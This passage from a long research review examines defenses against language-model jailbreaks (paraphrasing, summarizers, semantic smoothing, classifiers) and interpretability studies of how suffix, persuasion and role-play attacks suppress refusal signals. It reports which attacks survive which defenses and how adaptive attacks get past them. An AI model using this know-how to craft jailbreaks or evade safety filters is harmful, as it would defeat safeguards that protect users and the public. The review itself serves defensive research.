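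The one prompt printed in full sets up a role-play and then asks only for a short reply confirming that the model has understood. A model that agreed would not yet have produced anything harmful. If many of the prompts are like this, the ASR partly measures whether a model accepts a role. Three people checked some of the judge's decisions, but the preprint does not report how often they agreed with the judge.

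The audit also misclassifies PAIR and another automated method, AutoDAN, by grouping them with GCG as token-level attacks that produce statistically unusual text. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR's prompts as semantic and contrast them with token-level attacks. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak and repeatedly recombines and rewords its best versions. In *AutoDAN* (2023), the resulting prompts had GPT-2 perplexities of 37 to 54, compared with 459 to 1,532 for GCG, and a perplexity filter did not reduce their success. Early research on surface defenses therefore already included fluent attacks, as in Robey and colleagues' own tests of SmoothLLM on PAIR.

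The perplexity result should carry over to persuasion almost unchanged, since persuasive rewrites also have low perplexity. The SmoothLLM result is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that most persuasive prompts survive character noise. The attackers in the audit did not adapt their prompts to the defenses, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. There is no comparable evidence for erase-and-check. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Pratap and colleagues report results for persuasive prompts alone, and the outcome would depend on whether the filter detects reworded harmful requests.

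## Replacing character noise with rewriting and summarizing

A defense can reword the whole prompt while trying to preserve its meaning, instead of damaging words at random as character noise does. This should work against an optimized suffix, because the suffix is gibberish with little meaning to preserve. A persuasive prompt is harder to treat this way because its argument is part of its meaning, so a rewriting program has to leave something out to weaken it.

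### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each GCG prompt before the attacked model received it. The table gives the attack success rates, with the rate for plain harmful requests in the last column.

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca, another small open model, rarely refused even plain requests, so removing the suffix could not help much. Its attack success rate fell below 95% only because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. Some of the protection therefore came from ChatGPT's safety training.

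A paraphraser can turn a GCG suffix into a readable instruction instead of discarding it. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. The suffix disappeared from 17 and became an instruction in the other 83, such as to use a cheerful tone, reply in Korean or write in the style of a poem. Evaluators then saw one reply and two paraphrases made from different suffixes. They picked the paraphrase that matched the reply 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the gibberish influences what the model writes. The exact string still matters, because a vote over paraphrased copies reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 12%.

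A faithful paraphrase of the persuasive sentence about smoking might be "People who smoke are more likely to get lung cancer, heart disease and breathing problems," which makes the same argument in new words. When Zeng and colleagues paraphrased their persuasive prompts, the attack success rate fell from more than 90% on each model but was still 34% on Llama 2, 58% on GPT-3.5 and 60% on GPT-4.

That is a much larger reduction than character noise achieved, and the surviving argument doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that the attack had searched for wordings that worked, and the paraphraser replaced them with untested ones. ChatGPT may also have refused to paraphrase some of the prompts, as it did in the Maryland test.

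Paraphrasing also makes ordinary answers worse. It lowered AlpacaEval scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that this caused part of the loss. GPT-4's MT-Bench score fell from 8.97 to 7.99, a larger drop than retokenization caused.

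An attacker who knows the paraphraser can target it too. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a string that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This required access to Llama 2's parameters. An attack that writes fluent text can get around the defense more easily by revising its prompts. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of a fixed set of PAIR prompts from 100% to 36%. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the paraphrased system, it succeeded on 70% of requests, close to the 76% it reached in the same test without a defense.

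### Summaries and a warning about persuasion

A summary can leave out the reasons that a paraphrase keeps. It could reduce the persuasive message about smoking to "Please quit smoking." If the hidden request is harmful, the model receives it in the plain form that safety training taught it to refuse.

Zeng and colleagues tested two summarizers. They instructed GPT-4 to state the core question of a prompt, and they fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 for the task. They also used a one-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message) to tell the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. The table gives the success rates of the persuasive prompts and the effect of each defense on GPT-4's ordinary answers.

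| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Untuned summarizer | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The tuned summarizer had learned from the same style of persuasion that it later had to remove, an advantage that a real defender might lack. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 50 persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them, plus 50 ordinary instructions so that it would not turn every message into a harmful request. The persuasive prompts came from the same pool of 230 that had trained the attack's rewriting model, although the requests in the main experiment were different.

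The summarizer also worked on attacks outside its training data. PAIR succeeded on at most 6% of requests to each model and GCG on at most 8%. On Claude 2, the summarizer stopped all 376 of the handwritten jailbreaks that had worked in Zeng and colleagues' test, and every successful attack among 23,100 variants of them. It had therefore learned more than how to undo 40 persuasion techniques. However, none of these attacks was adapted to the summarizer.

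The gap between the two summarizers may help explain why persuasive prompts work. Untuned GPT-4 could have removed the reasons for complying but kept the request's mild wording, whereas the tuned summarizer had learned to restore the blunt original. If that happened often, the mild wording accounts for much of the attack's success. The success rates alone can't confirm this, because GPT-4 may also have kept some of the reasons.

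Both summarizers discard details that ordinary users need. Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for a film review in English and all lower case. The summary kept the lower-case requirement but dropped the one for English. This kind of loss probably explains much of the fall in GPT-4's MT-Bench score.

The system prompt hardly affected ordinary answers and was especially effective on GPT-3.5. It also reduced GCG's success on that model from 86% to zero, even though GCG's gibberish suffixes contain no visible argument. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a suffix might work as a persuasive message that only a language model can interpret. More simply, new text before a fragile suffix might disrupt it, or a reminder about right and wrong might make the model refuse more often in general. Testing an unrelated sentence of the same length, and a moral reminder that doesn't mention persuasion,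 would help separate these effects.

### Semantic smoothing

SemanticSmooth, Ji and colleagues' version of semantic smoothing, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its character noise with seven kinds of rewriting. It can correct spelling, put verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it or reformat it. The protected model does the rewriting, so this step needs no second language model.

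These changes suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling alters much of a GCG suffix but almost nothing in a fluent prompt, while a summary can remove an invented scene. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a policy, to choose a transformation for each prompt. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_a,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x')}\left[-J(F(T(x')))\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_b,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\left[C(F(T(x)))\right].$$

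Here $p_a$ is a set of jailbreak prompts and $p_b$ a set of ordinary ones. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, picks the transformation $T$, and $F$ gives the model's reply to the transformed prompt. $J$ is 1 if the reply answers a harmful request and −1 if it refuses, while $C$ is 1 for a correct answer to an ordinary prompt and −1 for a wrong one. The first term rewards refusing jailbreaks, and the second rewards answering ordinary prompts correctly.

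The table gives results on Vicuna 13B. The fixed PAIR prompts came from attacks on the undefended model. In the next column, PAIR could revise its prompts against the defense. The last column gives the share of formatting and content requirements that the model met on ordinary instructions.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, revised | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
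| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 52% | 68% | 42.9% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Random choice of rewriting | 8% | 44% | 58% | 30.7% |
| Learned policy | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

The learned policy defended against PAIR much better than SmoothLLM did and preserved nearly all of Vicuna's performance on ordinary instructions. Fixed PAIR prompts also succeeded less often against the policy than against SmoothLLM's swaps on Llama 2 (24% versus 36%) and GPT-3.5 (28% versus 60%). Erase-and-check stopped more of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna than either of the other defenses, but it reduced the share of requirements met to 22.9%.

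Spelling correction is a useful comparison for these figures because PAIR's prompts rarely contain spelling errors. It still reduced the success rate of the fixed prompts from 100% to 52%. Much of that drop probably came from prompts that had worked once but failed when the model answered them again. SmoothLLM's 46% is only six points lower, which is little evidence that character noise itself disrupts PAIR on Vicuna. The difference is larger when PAIR can revise its prompts, with a success rate of 48% against SmoothLLM and 68% against spelling correction.

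The policy depends on telling attacks from ordinary prompts. It favored summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling correction and changes of tense for harmless instructions. Ji and colleagues trained it on examples of GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test, which gave it an advantage on those tests. It also did well on material it had not seen. AutoDAN succeeded on 26% of requests to Vicuna, and Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell only from 86.9% to 84.4%.

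### Filling in masked words

Ji, Hou and colleagues also worked on self-denoised smoothing in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024). The method hides random words and has the protected model fill them in. When more than 60% of the words are hidden, it deletes the gaps instead, because the model's replacements could change the meaning.

Ji and colleagues counted a defense as successful only when the model recognized the harmful prompt and refused, so a confused reply did not count. Against fixed GCG prompts on Vicuna, SmoothLLM succeeded 86% of the time when it changed 5% or 10% of the characters, but only 24% of the time when it changed 30%. The researchers attribute such drops to replies in which the model said it did not understand. Self-denoised smoothing succeeded on every prompt with 30% of the words hidden.

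The gains were smaller against PAIR. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, self-denoised smoothing withstood 68% of attacks at its best setting and SmoothLLM withstood 56%, compared with 28% for the undefended model. Filling the gaps barely changed accuracy in classifying short texts by sentiment or news by topic. Those tasks require only a single label, so the results are little evidence of how the defense affects longer answers.

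### Disrupting and then repairing

DR-Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026, applies SmoothLLM's idea and then semantic smoothing. It randomly changes characters or whole words in each copy of the prompt, repairs the copy with one of the seven rewriting operations, and then takes a vote. Lin and colleagues expected the repaired text to be easier for the model to interpret than misspelled text, but different enough from the original to break an attack.

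The table gives PAIR's success rate with fixed prompts, followed by accuracy on ordinary instructions. SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing both use a learned policy here.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | DR-Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98% / 38.1% | 52% / 19.8% | 22% / 35.4% | 20% / 36.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12% / 36.6% | 6% / 17.0% | 4% / 30.9% | 2% / 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% / 61.6% | 24% / 31.3% | 14% / 56.2% | 10% / 58.0% |
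| GPT-3.5 | 56% / 63.2% | 34% / 44.0% | 24% / 58.7% | 12% / 61.2% |

DR-Smoothing also kept GCG's success rate at or below 1% on the three open models, while under SmoothLLM the rate was 8.6% on Vicuna and 12% on Qwen2.5. Allowing PAIR to revise its prompts raised its success rate against DR-Smoothing by at most four percentage points. DR-Smoothing was weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo, which succeeded 38% of the time on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5.

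It is less clear whether the extra stage of noise helps against fluent attacks. DR-Smoothing improved on SemanticSmooth by only two to four points on the open models, but by 12 on GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues tested the noise without the repair stage, but report that comparison only for GCG.

Another possible reason DR-Smoothing performs better on ordinary instructions is that it answers the original prompt when the vote favors answering, while SemanticSmooth returns a reply to a rewritten copy. SemanticSmooth might do as well if it also answered the original prompt. However, this approach lets a persuasive prompt that passes the vote reach the model unchanged.

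A separate comparison shows that the type of noise matters. Lin and colleagues made ten copies of each prompt and changed 10% of each copy, using one kind of change at a time.

| Attack | No defense | Character changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95% | 3–10% | 17–26% |
| PAIR | 98% | 72–78% | 50–60% |

Character changes worked better against gibberish, and word changes worked better against fluent text. Replacing a word can remove part of an argument or a scene, whereas a misspelled word usually remains recognizable. Still, half or more of PAIR's attacks succeeded despite the word changes. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR in the main comparison than character changes did in this test, so the two tests probably used different settings.

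Lin and colleagues describe their defense as guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the vote. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy draws a refusal. They prove that $N$ copies will stop the attack with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the bound from Lin and colleagues requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89, although the exact vote calculation requires only about 0.70. To work out how much noise would raise $\alpha$ to 0.89, they assume that the chance of refusal starts at zero and grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that changes. If changing 10% of a persuasive prompt raised the chance of refusal by only ten percentage points, the bound would require changing 89% of the prompt. The same amount of noise would leave little of an ordinary question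 intact.

### Rewriting tested on ordinary-language jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the independent audit that used 100 mostly role-play jailbreaks, found a mean attack success rate of 16.0% for semantic smoothing with seven rewritten copies, compared with 13.3% for no defense. The rate rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. Chance could explain both increases, but the rewriting clearly didn't produce the large reductions that Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found against PAIR attacks.

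The attacks differed, and the choice of rewriting may also have mattered, because a rewriting that preserves a role-play scene also preserves the attack. In Ji and colleagues' test on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded more than twice as often against randomly chosen transformations as against the learned policy.

None of these experiments settles how well semantic smoothing would work against persuasive rewrites. The main experiments on SemanticSmooth, self-denoised smoothing and DR-Smoothing used GCG, PAIR and, for two of these defenses, a version of AutoDAN. The abstract of Ji and colleagues' 2025 version adds handwritten jailbreaks and another automated attack, PromptRS, but does not mention persuasive rewrites. PAIR is only partly a persuasion attack, so Zeng and colleagues' tests of paraphrasing and summarizing remain the most direct evidence.

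### Classifiers in commercial systems

A learned policy or a tuned summarizer has to interpret a prompt to treat it correctly. Developers can also train a separate classifier to judge content directly. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. They trained both on synthetic examples based on written rules about what the model may and may not help with, varying the language and style to include known kinds of jailbreak. An improved version raised the refusal rate for real users' messages by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

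Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out content about biology and a second model that checks whether it is dangerous. Both safeguards assess content, and neither company describes random character changes as part of them. However, these safeguards cover only a few severe kinds of harm, and companies may not disclose everything they use.

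Checking the reply is especially useful against persuasion because the classifier can look for dangerous instructions regardless of which argument led the model to write them. An attacker would then have to disguise the reply as well as the request.

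## What happens inside the model under each attack

Attack success rates are based only on a model's inputs and outputs. With an open model, researchers can also record its internal activations and change them to see whether the answer changes. These experiments can show whether the model still represents a request as harmful when it complies, and whether adversarial suffixes and persuasion interfere with the same internal signal.

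### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The list of numbers it holds for a token after a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the tokens at the end of a prompt can reflect all of it.

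A direction is a pattern of change across these numbers that goes with some property of the text. To find one for harm, researchers average the activations $h(x)$ over a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, then subtract:

$$v=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x).$$

If each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2), subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (4, 0). Only the first number would separate the two groups. Researchers often measure the cosine similarity between a new prompt's activation and the direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

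A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether an attack will succeed. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. An intervention tests whether it does by adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs. If the answer changes, the activations along that direction affect the answer.

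Outside researchers can't do this with commercial models because their internal numbers are not public. Most of the experiments below used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

### The refusal direction and one suffix

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests, using the tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but they refused far fewer once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction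 barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply broken the models.

This intervention is evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect and acknowledge that it might represent something like harm or danger.

They then tested how an optimized suffix affects the refusal direction, using 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused. They ran each request alone, with a single adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal direction was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

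The change seems to happen through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens into a token's activation. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads (separate units that each perform attention) that contributed most to the refusal direction. On plain requests, these heads attended mainly to the request. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention towards its own tokens, and they then contributed much less to refusal.

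Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix cannot alter the activations of the request before it. Anything the model has computed there about the request's harm remains, and the suffix can work only by changing what information passes from those activations to later tokens. A persuasive rewrite can change the activations themselves because it replaces the words of the request.

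One suffix on a very small model is a narrow basis for a general account of suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) paired 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with 741 harmful instructions, making nearly 900,000 prompts, and repeated its most important tests on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each suffix had been optimized for a single request, but most also worked on some of the others. The study again traces the strength of suffixes to attention.

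### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model that refuses less might have stopped treating the request as harmful, or it might still treat it as harmful and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these two cases in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at two places, the last token of the user's message and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that start the model's turn.

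At the end of the message, the models represented harmful requests they had accepted much like harmful requests they had refused. At the end of the prompt, they represented the same requests much like harmless ones they had accepted. The reverse held for harmless requests that the models had refused, such as a question to Llama 3 about how to "strangle options", a finance term. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect mainly harm, and the later one mainly refusal.

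Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference matters to the model's behavior, using a task in which the two signals should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model normally answered "No" to harmless requests. Adding the direction taken from the end of the message tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Adding the direction taken from the end of the prompt generally left the answer as "No", which is also a word of refusal. So the first direction changed the model's judgment of the request, while the second mostly changed whether its reply sounded like a refusal.

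The harm and refusal signals are still connected. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, although the effect was much weaker in the other two models. The harm direction also varied more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction did, which suggests the models represent several kinds of harm but represent refusal more uniformly.

*Representation Engineering*, a 2023 study, found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm. Arditi and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with their own finding that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. If models represent harm and refusal separately, both results can be right.

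### The harm signal under suffixes and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues applied the same measurements to GCG suffixes, to persuasive rewrites in the style of Zeng and colleagues, and to handwritten templates into which an attacker inserts a request. Each prompt's harm score compares its activation at the end of the message with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{harm}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\right)-\cos\left(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\right)\right].$$

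A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful average. The table gives the share of harmful prompts with a positive score. All the harmful prompts tested had got past the model's refusals, and those in the last column did so without a jailbreak.

| Model | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
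| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

When a suffix attack succeeded, the models almost always still represented the prompt as harmful, but the refusal signal had generally disappeared. Successful persuasive prompts looked harmless by this measure more often, with more than half doing so in Llama 2 and a quarter to a third in the other two models. The rest still looked harmful, so persuasive rewrites seem to succeed in at least two ways. Some obscure the harm, while others get the model to comply even though it still represents the prompt as harmful.

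The contrast with suffixes is clearest in Llama 2. In the other two models, persuasive prompts had positive scores more often than the plain requests in the last column, though the plain requests came from a different and more varied benchmark. In Qwen2, templates hid the harm more often than persuasion did. The suffix figures may also slightly overstate how well the score detects harm, because they cover only harmful requests, and gibberish attached to a harmless request might raise the score too.

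A prompt can get a low harm score without its argument persuading the model. Zhao and colleagues identify refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a rewrite that drifted into a harmless question and got a harmless answer could count as a successful attack. They also tested the prompts on the classifier Llama Guard 3, which flagged nearly all of the suffix attacks but only 0% to 17.8% of the persuasive ones. Because Llama Guard only labels text and doesn't carry out requests, its misses suggest that the rewording at least partly explains the low scores.

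### Rewritten requests and requests left intact

If rewording is what weakens the harm signal, other attacks that reword the request should weaken it too, and fluent attacks that leave the request unchanged should not. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It measures both signals for successful prompts from three attacks, before the model begins its reply.

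PAIR, which rewords requests and borrows some persuasion techniques, pushed the harm signal below zero but left the refusal signal active. DAN, a family of prompts that give the model a persona without rules, left the harm signal in place but lowered the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code, lowered both. In its effect on these signals, a fluent persona prompt is more like a gibberish suffix than a PAIR prompt. Chua and colleagues left out GCG, the suffix attack, because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it, so the comparison with suffixes draws on different studies and models.

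The PAIR result is hard to explain, because a model with an active refusal signal should refuse. Chua and colleagues say in summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which does not fit their own measurement for PAIR. A refusal signal may have little effect when nothing else marks the prompt as harmful, or the signal at the layer they chose to show may not be the one that determines the answer. The choice of layer matters because in Llama 3.1 the harm and refusal directions largely coincide in the middle layers and separate only in the later ones.

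Chua and colleagues also measured activations as the model wrote its answer. Under both DAN and PAIR, the harm and refusal signals rose to about the level seen in other harmful replies, even though PAIR had hidden the harm in the prompt. They conclude that the model detects harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its response. The chart behind this conclusion uses the token where each type of attack gave its strongest signal, so the signal may be weaker in most of the reply.

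On this basis, they trained the models to activate the two signals together on harmful material, in both the prompt and the reply. The average success rate across four attacks fell by more than three quarters on both models. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than changing one activation and observing the result, because the training also included ordinary refusal examples, which could account for some of the improvement.

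The most detailed evidence on fluent attacks that leave the request's wording unchanged comes from role-play. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four prompts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions, and tested them on three families of models. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The average difference in activations within pairs measures how far the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, with topic and form held nearly constant.

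Let $r$ be this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference when the same requests appear inside the role-play. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the share of the original distinction that survives is

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}.$$

A value near 1 means the role-play left the distinction at full strength, and a value near 0 means almost none of it remains along the original direction. When role-play overcame a refusal, the distinction stayed strong at the tokens of the request but shrank at the tokens just before the reply. It shrank less when the model still refused.

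Part of this follows from how the models work. Instructions placed after the request can't change its activations, and the harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so some difference at the request must remain. The weakening just before the reply is more informative, and Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether it affects refusal. When they reversed selected changes that the role-play had made to the activations at that point, the models refused again. They had chosen the settings for their main tests on one set of requests and then tried them on others, which makes it less likely that the adjustment worked by chance.

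They also tested every combination of persona, scenario and instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others, so a role-play prompt's internal effect is not just the sum of its sentences' effects.

### One mechanism or several

These results suggest that attacks differ in which signal they weaken. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, earlier found signs of something common to all of them. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests, using Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two versions of Vicuna. For each effective type, they averaged the change in activations it caused and called the result a jailbreak vector. The vectors from different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, well above what unrelated vectors would have.

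They then subtracted one attack type's vector while the model answered prompts of every type in the set, using only prompts that had worked before. The success rate fell from 100% to an average of at most 14%, whichever vector they used. The vector from GCG suffixes reduced the rate to zero on the three models where they could test that vector, although most of the other attacks were fluent. Random vectors of the same size lowered the rate to between 57% and 71%, sometimes by making the answers incoherent, while the jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal.

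Ball and colleagues asked whether effective jailbreaks all weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Most of them lowered this signal, but the size of the drop did not predict success. On Vicuna 13B, a jailbreak that hides the request among writing tasks such as a sonnet and a haiku caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time. On Qwen1.5, an "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller drop and succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational.

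Ball and colleagues took their main harm direction from the marker at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal, so their result is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the drops in the signal became smaller on every model except MPT. We would expect this if some of the apparent loss of harm perception was really a loss of refusal.

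Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, infer instead that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. They studied 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. On types of attack included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. On a type left out of the training data, accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

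Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to the activations, which made the models more or less likely to comply. Probes that could capture a curved boundary between success and failure worked better for this than probes limited to a straight one, so a single direction may be too simple a description. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise cite later work that found several independent refusal directions. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. Many attacks also rarely worked, which left few successful examples to train the probes on. On Llama 3.2, the typical method succeeded on 2% of requests.

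The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A strong push towards refusal can stop an attack however it works. So if one vector stops many jailbreaks, they can all be stopped at the same point, but they may not all begin in the same way. A probe may learn features of particular attacks, such as a persona or a list of rules, and fail on a new attack even if the old and new attacks both end by suppressing refusal.

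*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the two attacks share an end point. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into many smaller features, most of them inactive at any moment. The study applied one to each of two models and tested harmful requests reworded to look harmless, as well as adversarial suffixes. The reworded requests succeeded 70% of the time. Refusal features changed little when the models still refused a reworded request, but changed more when the request succeeded. Some suffix tokens also strongly influenced refusal features. The suffixes came from another source because GCG did not work on either model.

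The evidence about the harm signal in persuasive rewrites is still mainly correlational. The clearest interventions involve plain requests, suffixes and role-play. An experimenter could extend them to persuasion by dividing successful persuasive prompts into those with high and low harm scores, then strengthening the harm signal in both groups. If persuasion works by hiding harm only in the low-score group, this should restore refusal much more often in that group than in the other.

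## What the cases imply about where the vulnerability lies

Each defense changes some features of a prompt and keeps others, so its effect on an attack suggests which features the attack needed. The table gives attack success rates with no defense and with each of six defenses. The figures for persuasive rewrites all come from Zeng and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5. Those for GCG and PAIR come from several studies, mostly on versions of Vicuna, so they are less comparable.

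| Defense | Changes or removes | Keeps | GCG suffixes | PAIR | Persuasive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise and a vote | Exact spelling, many tokens | Word order, most of the meaning | Vicuna: 98% → under 1% | Vicuna: 82% → 47% | 94% → 76–88% |
| Retokenization | Token boundaries | Wording | Vicuna: 79% → 52% | No result | 94% → 62% |
| Perplexity filter | Nothing, but blocks improbable text | Everything in prompts that pass | Vicuna: 95% → 0% | Vicuna: 98% → 96% | No result, but perplexity is low |
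| Paraphrase | Exact wording | Argument and request | Vicuna: 79% → 5% | Vicuna: 100% → 36% | 94% → 58% |
| Tuned summary | Argument, context, mild wording | Core request | GPT-3.5: 86% → 8% | GPT-3.5: 42% → 6% | 94% → 4% |
| System prompt against persuasion | Nothing, but adds an instruction | The whole prompt | GPT-3.5: 86% → 0% | GPT-3.5: 42% → 0% | 94% → 12% |

### The argument by premises

These results suggest an argument about where the weakness lies:

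1. If an attack survives the loss of a feature, it did not depend on that feature.
2. Persuasive rewrites mostly survive changes to characters and token boundaries.
3. They weaken when a defense removes the rhetoric.
4. Their effect therefore depends on how the model responds to meaning, and not on the text's encoding.

### Whether survival rules out dependence

The premise about survival is too strong when either of two features in a prompt would be enough on its own. Suppose a model lists reasons to quit smoking because the user cites both a doctor and a statistic. If either would have worked alone, deleting just one changes nothing, but the prompt still needs at least one of them. An attack that survives the removal of a feature therefore shows only that it did not need that feature given everything that remained.

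Fluent text is also redundant, so a defense may remove less than it seems to. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives this as the reason self-denoised smoothing should fail against role-play. The defense hides 30% of the prompt, but the other 70% largely determines the missing words, so the model restores the attack when it fills the gaps. The restoration was probably imperfect on Granite, where the attack success rate halved.

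When character noise changes 20% of the characters, a five-letter word still has about a one-in-three chance of staying intact ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). Zeng and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a prompt doesn't depend on its exact string, but it could still depend on a few important words that usually remain readable.

The premise also depends on the defense affecting only the attack. Noise might weaken both the attack and the model's tendency to refuse, and the two effects could cancel out. The rise in Phi-4's attack success rate under SmoothLLM, if it was real, would be a case where the loss of refusal outweighed the damage to the attack. An experimenter could test for this by adding the same noise to plain harmful requests. If the model refused them as often as before, weaker refusal could not be offsetting damage to the attack.

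### Whether failure means lost comprehension

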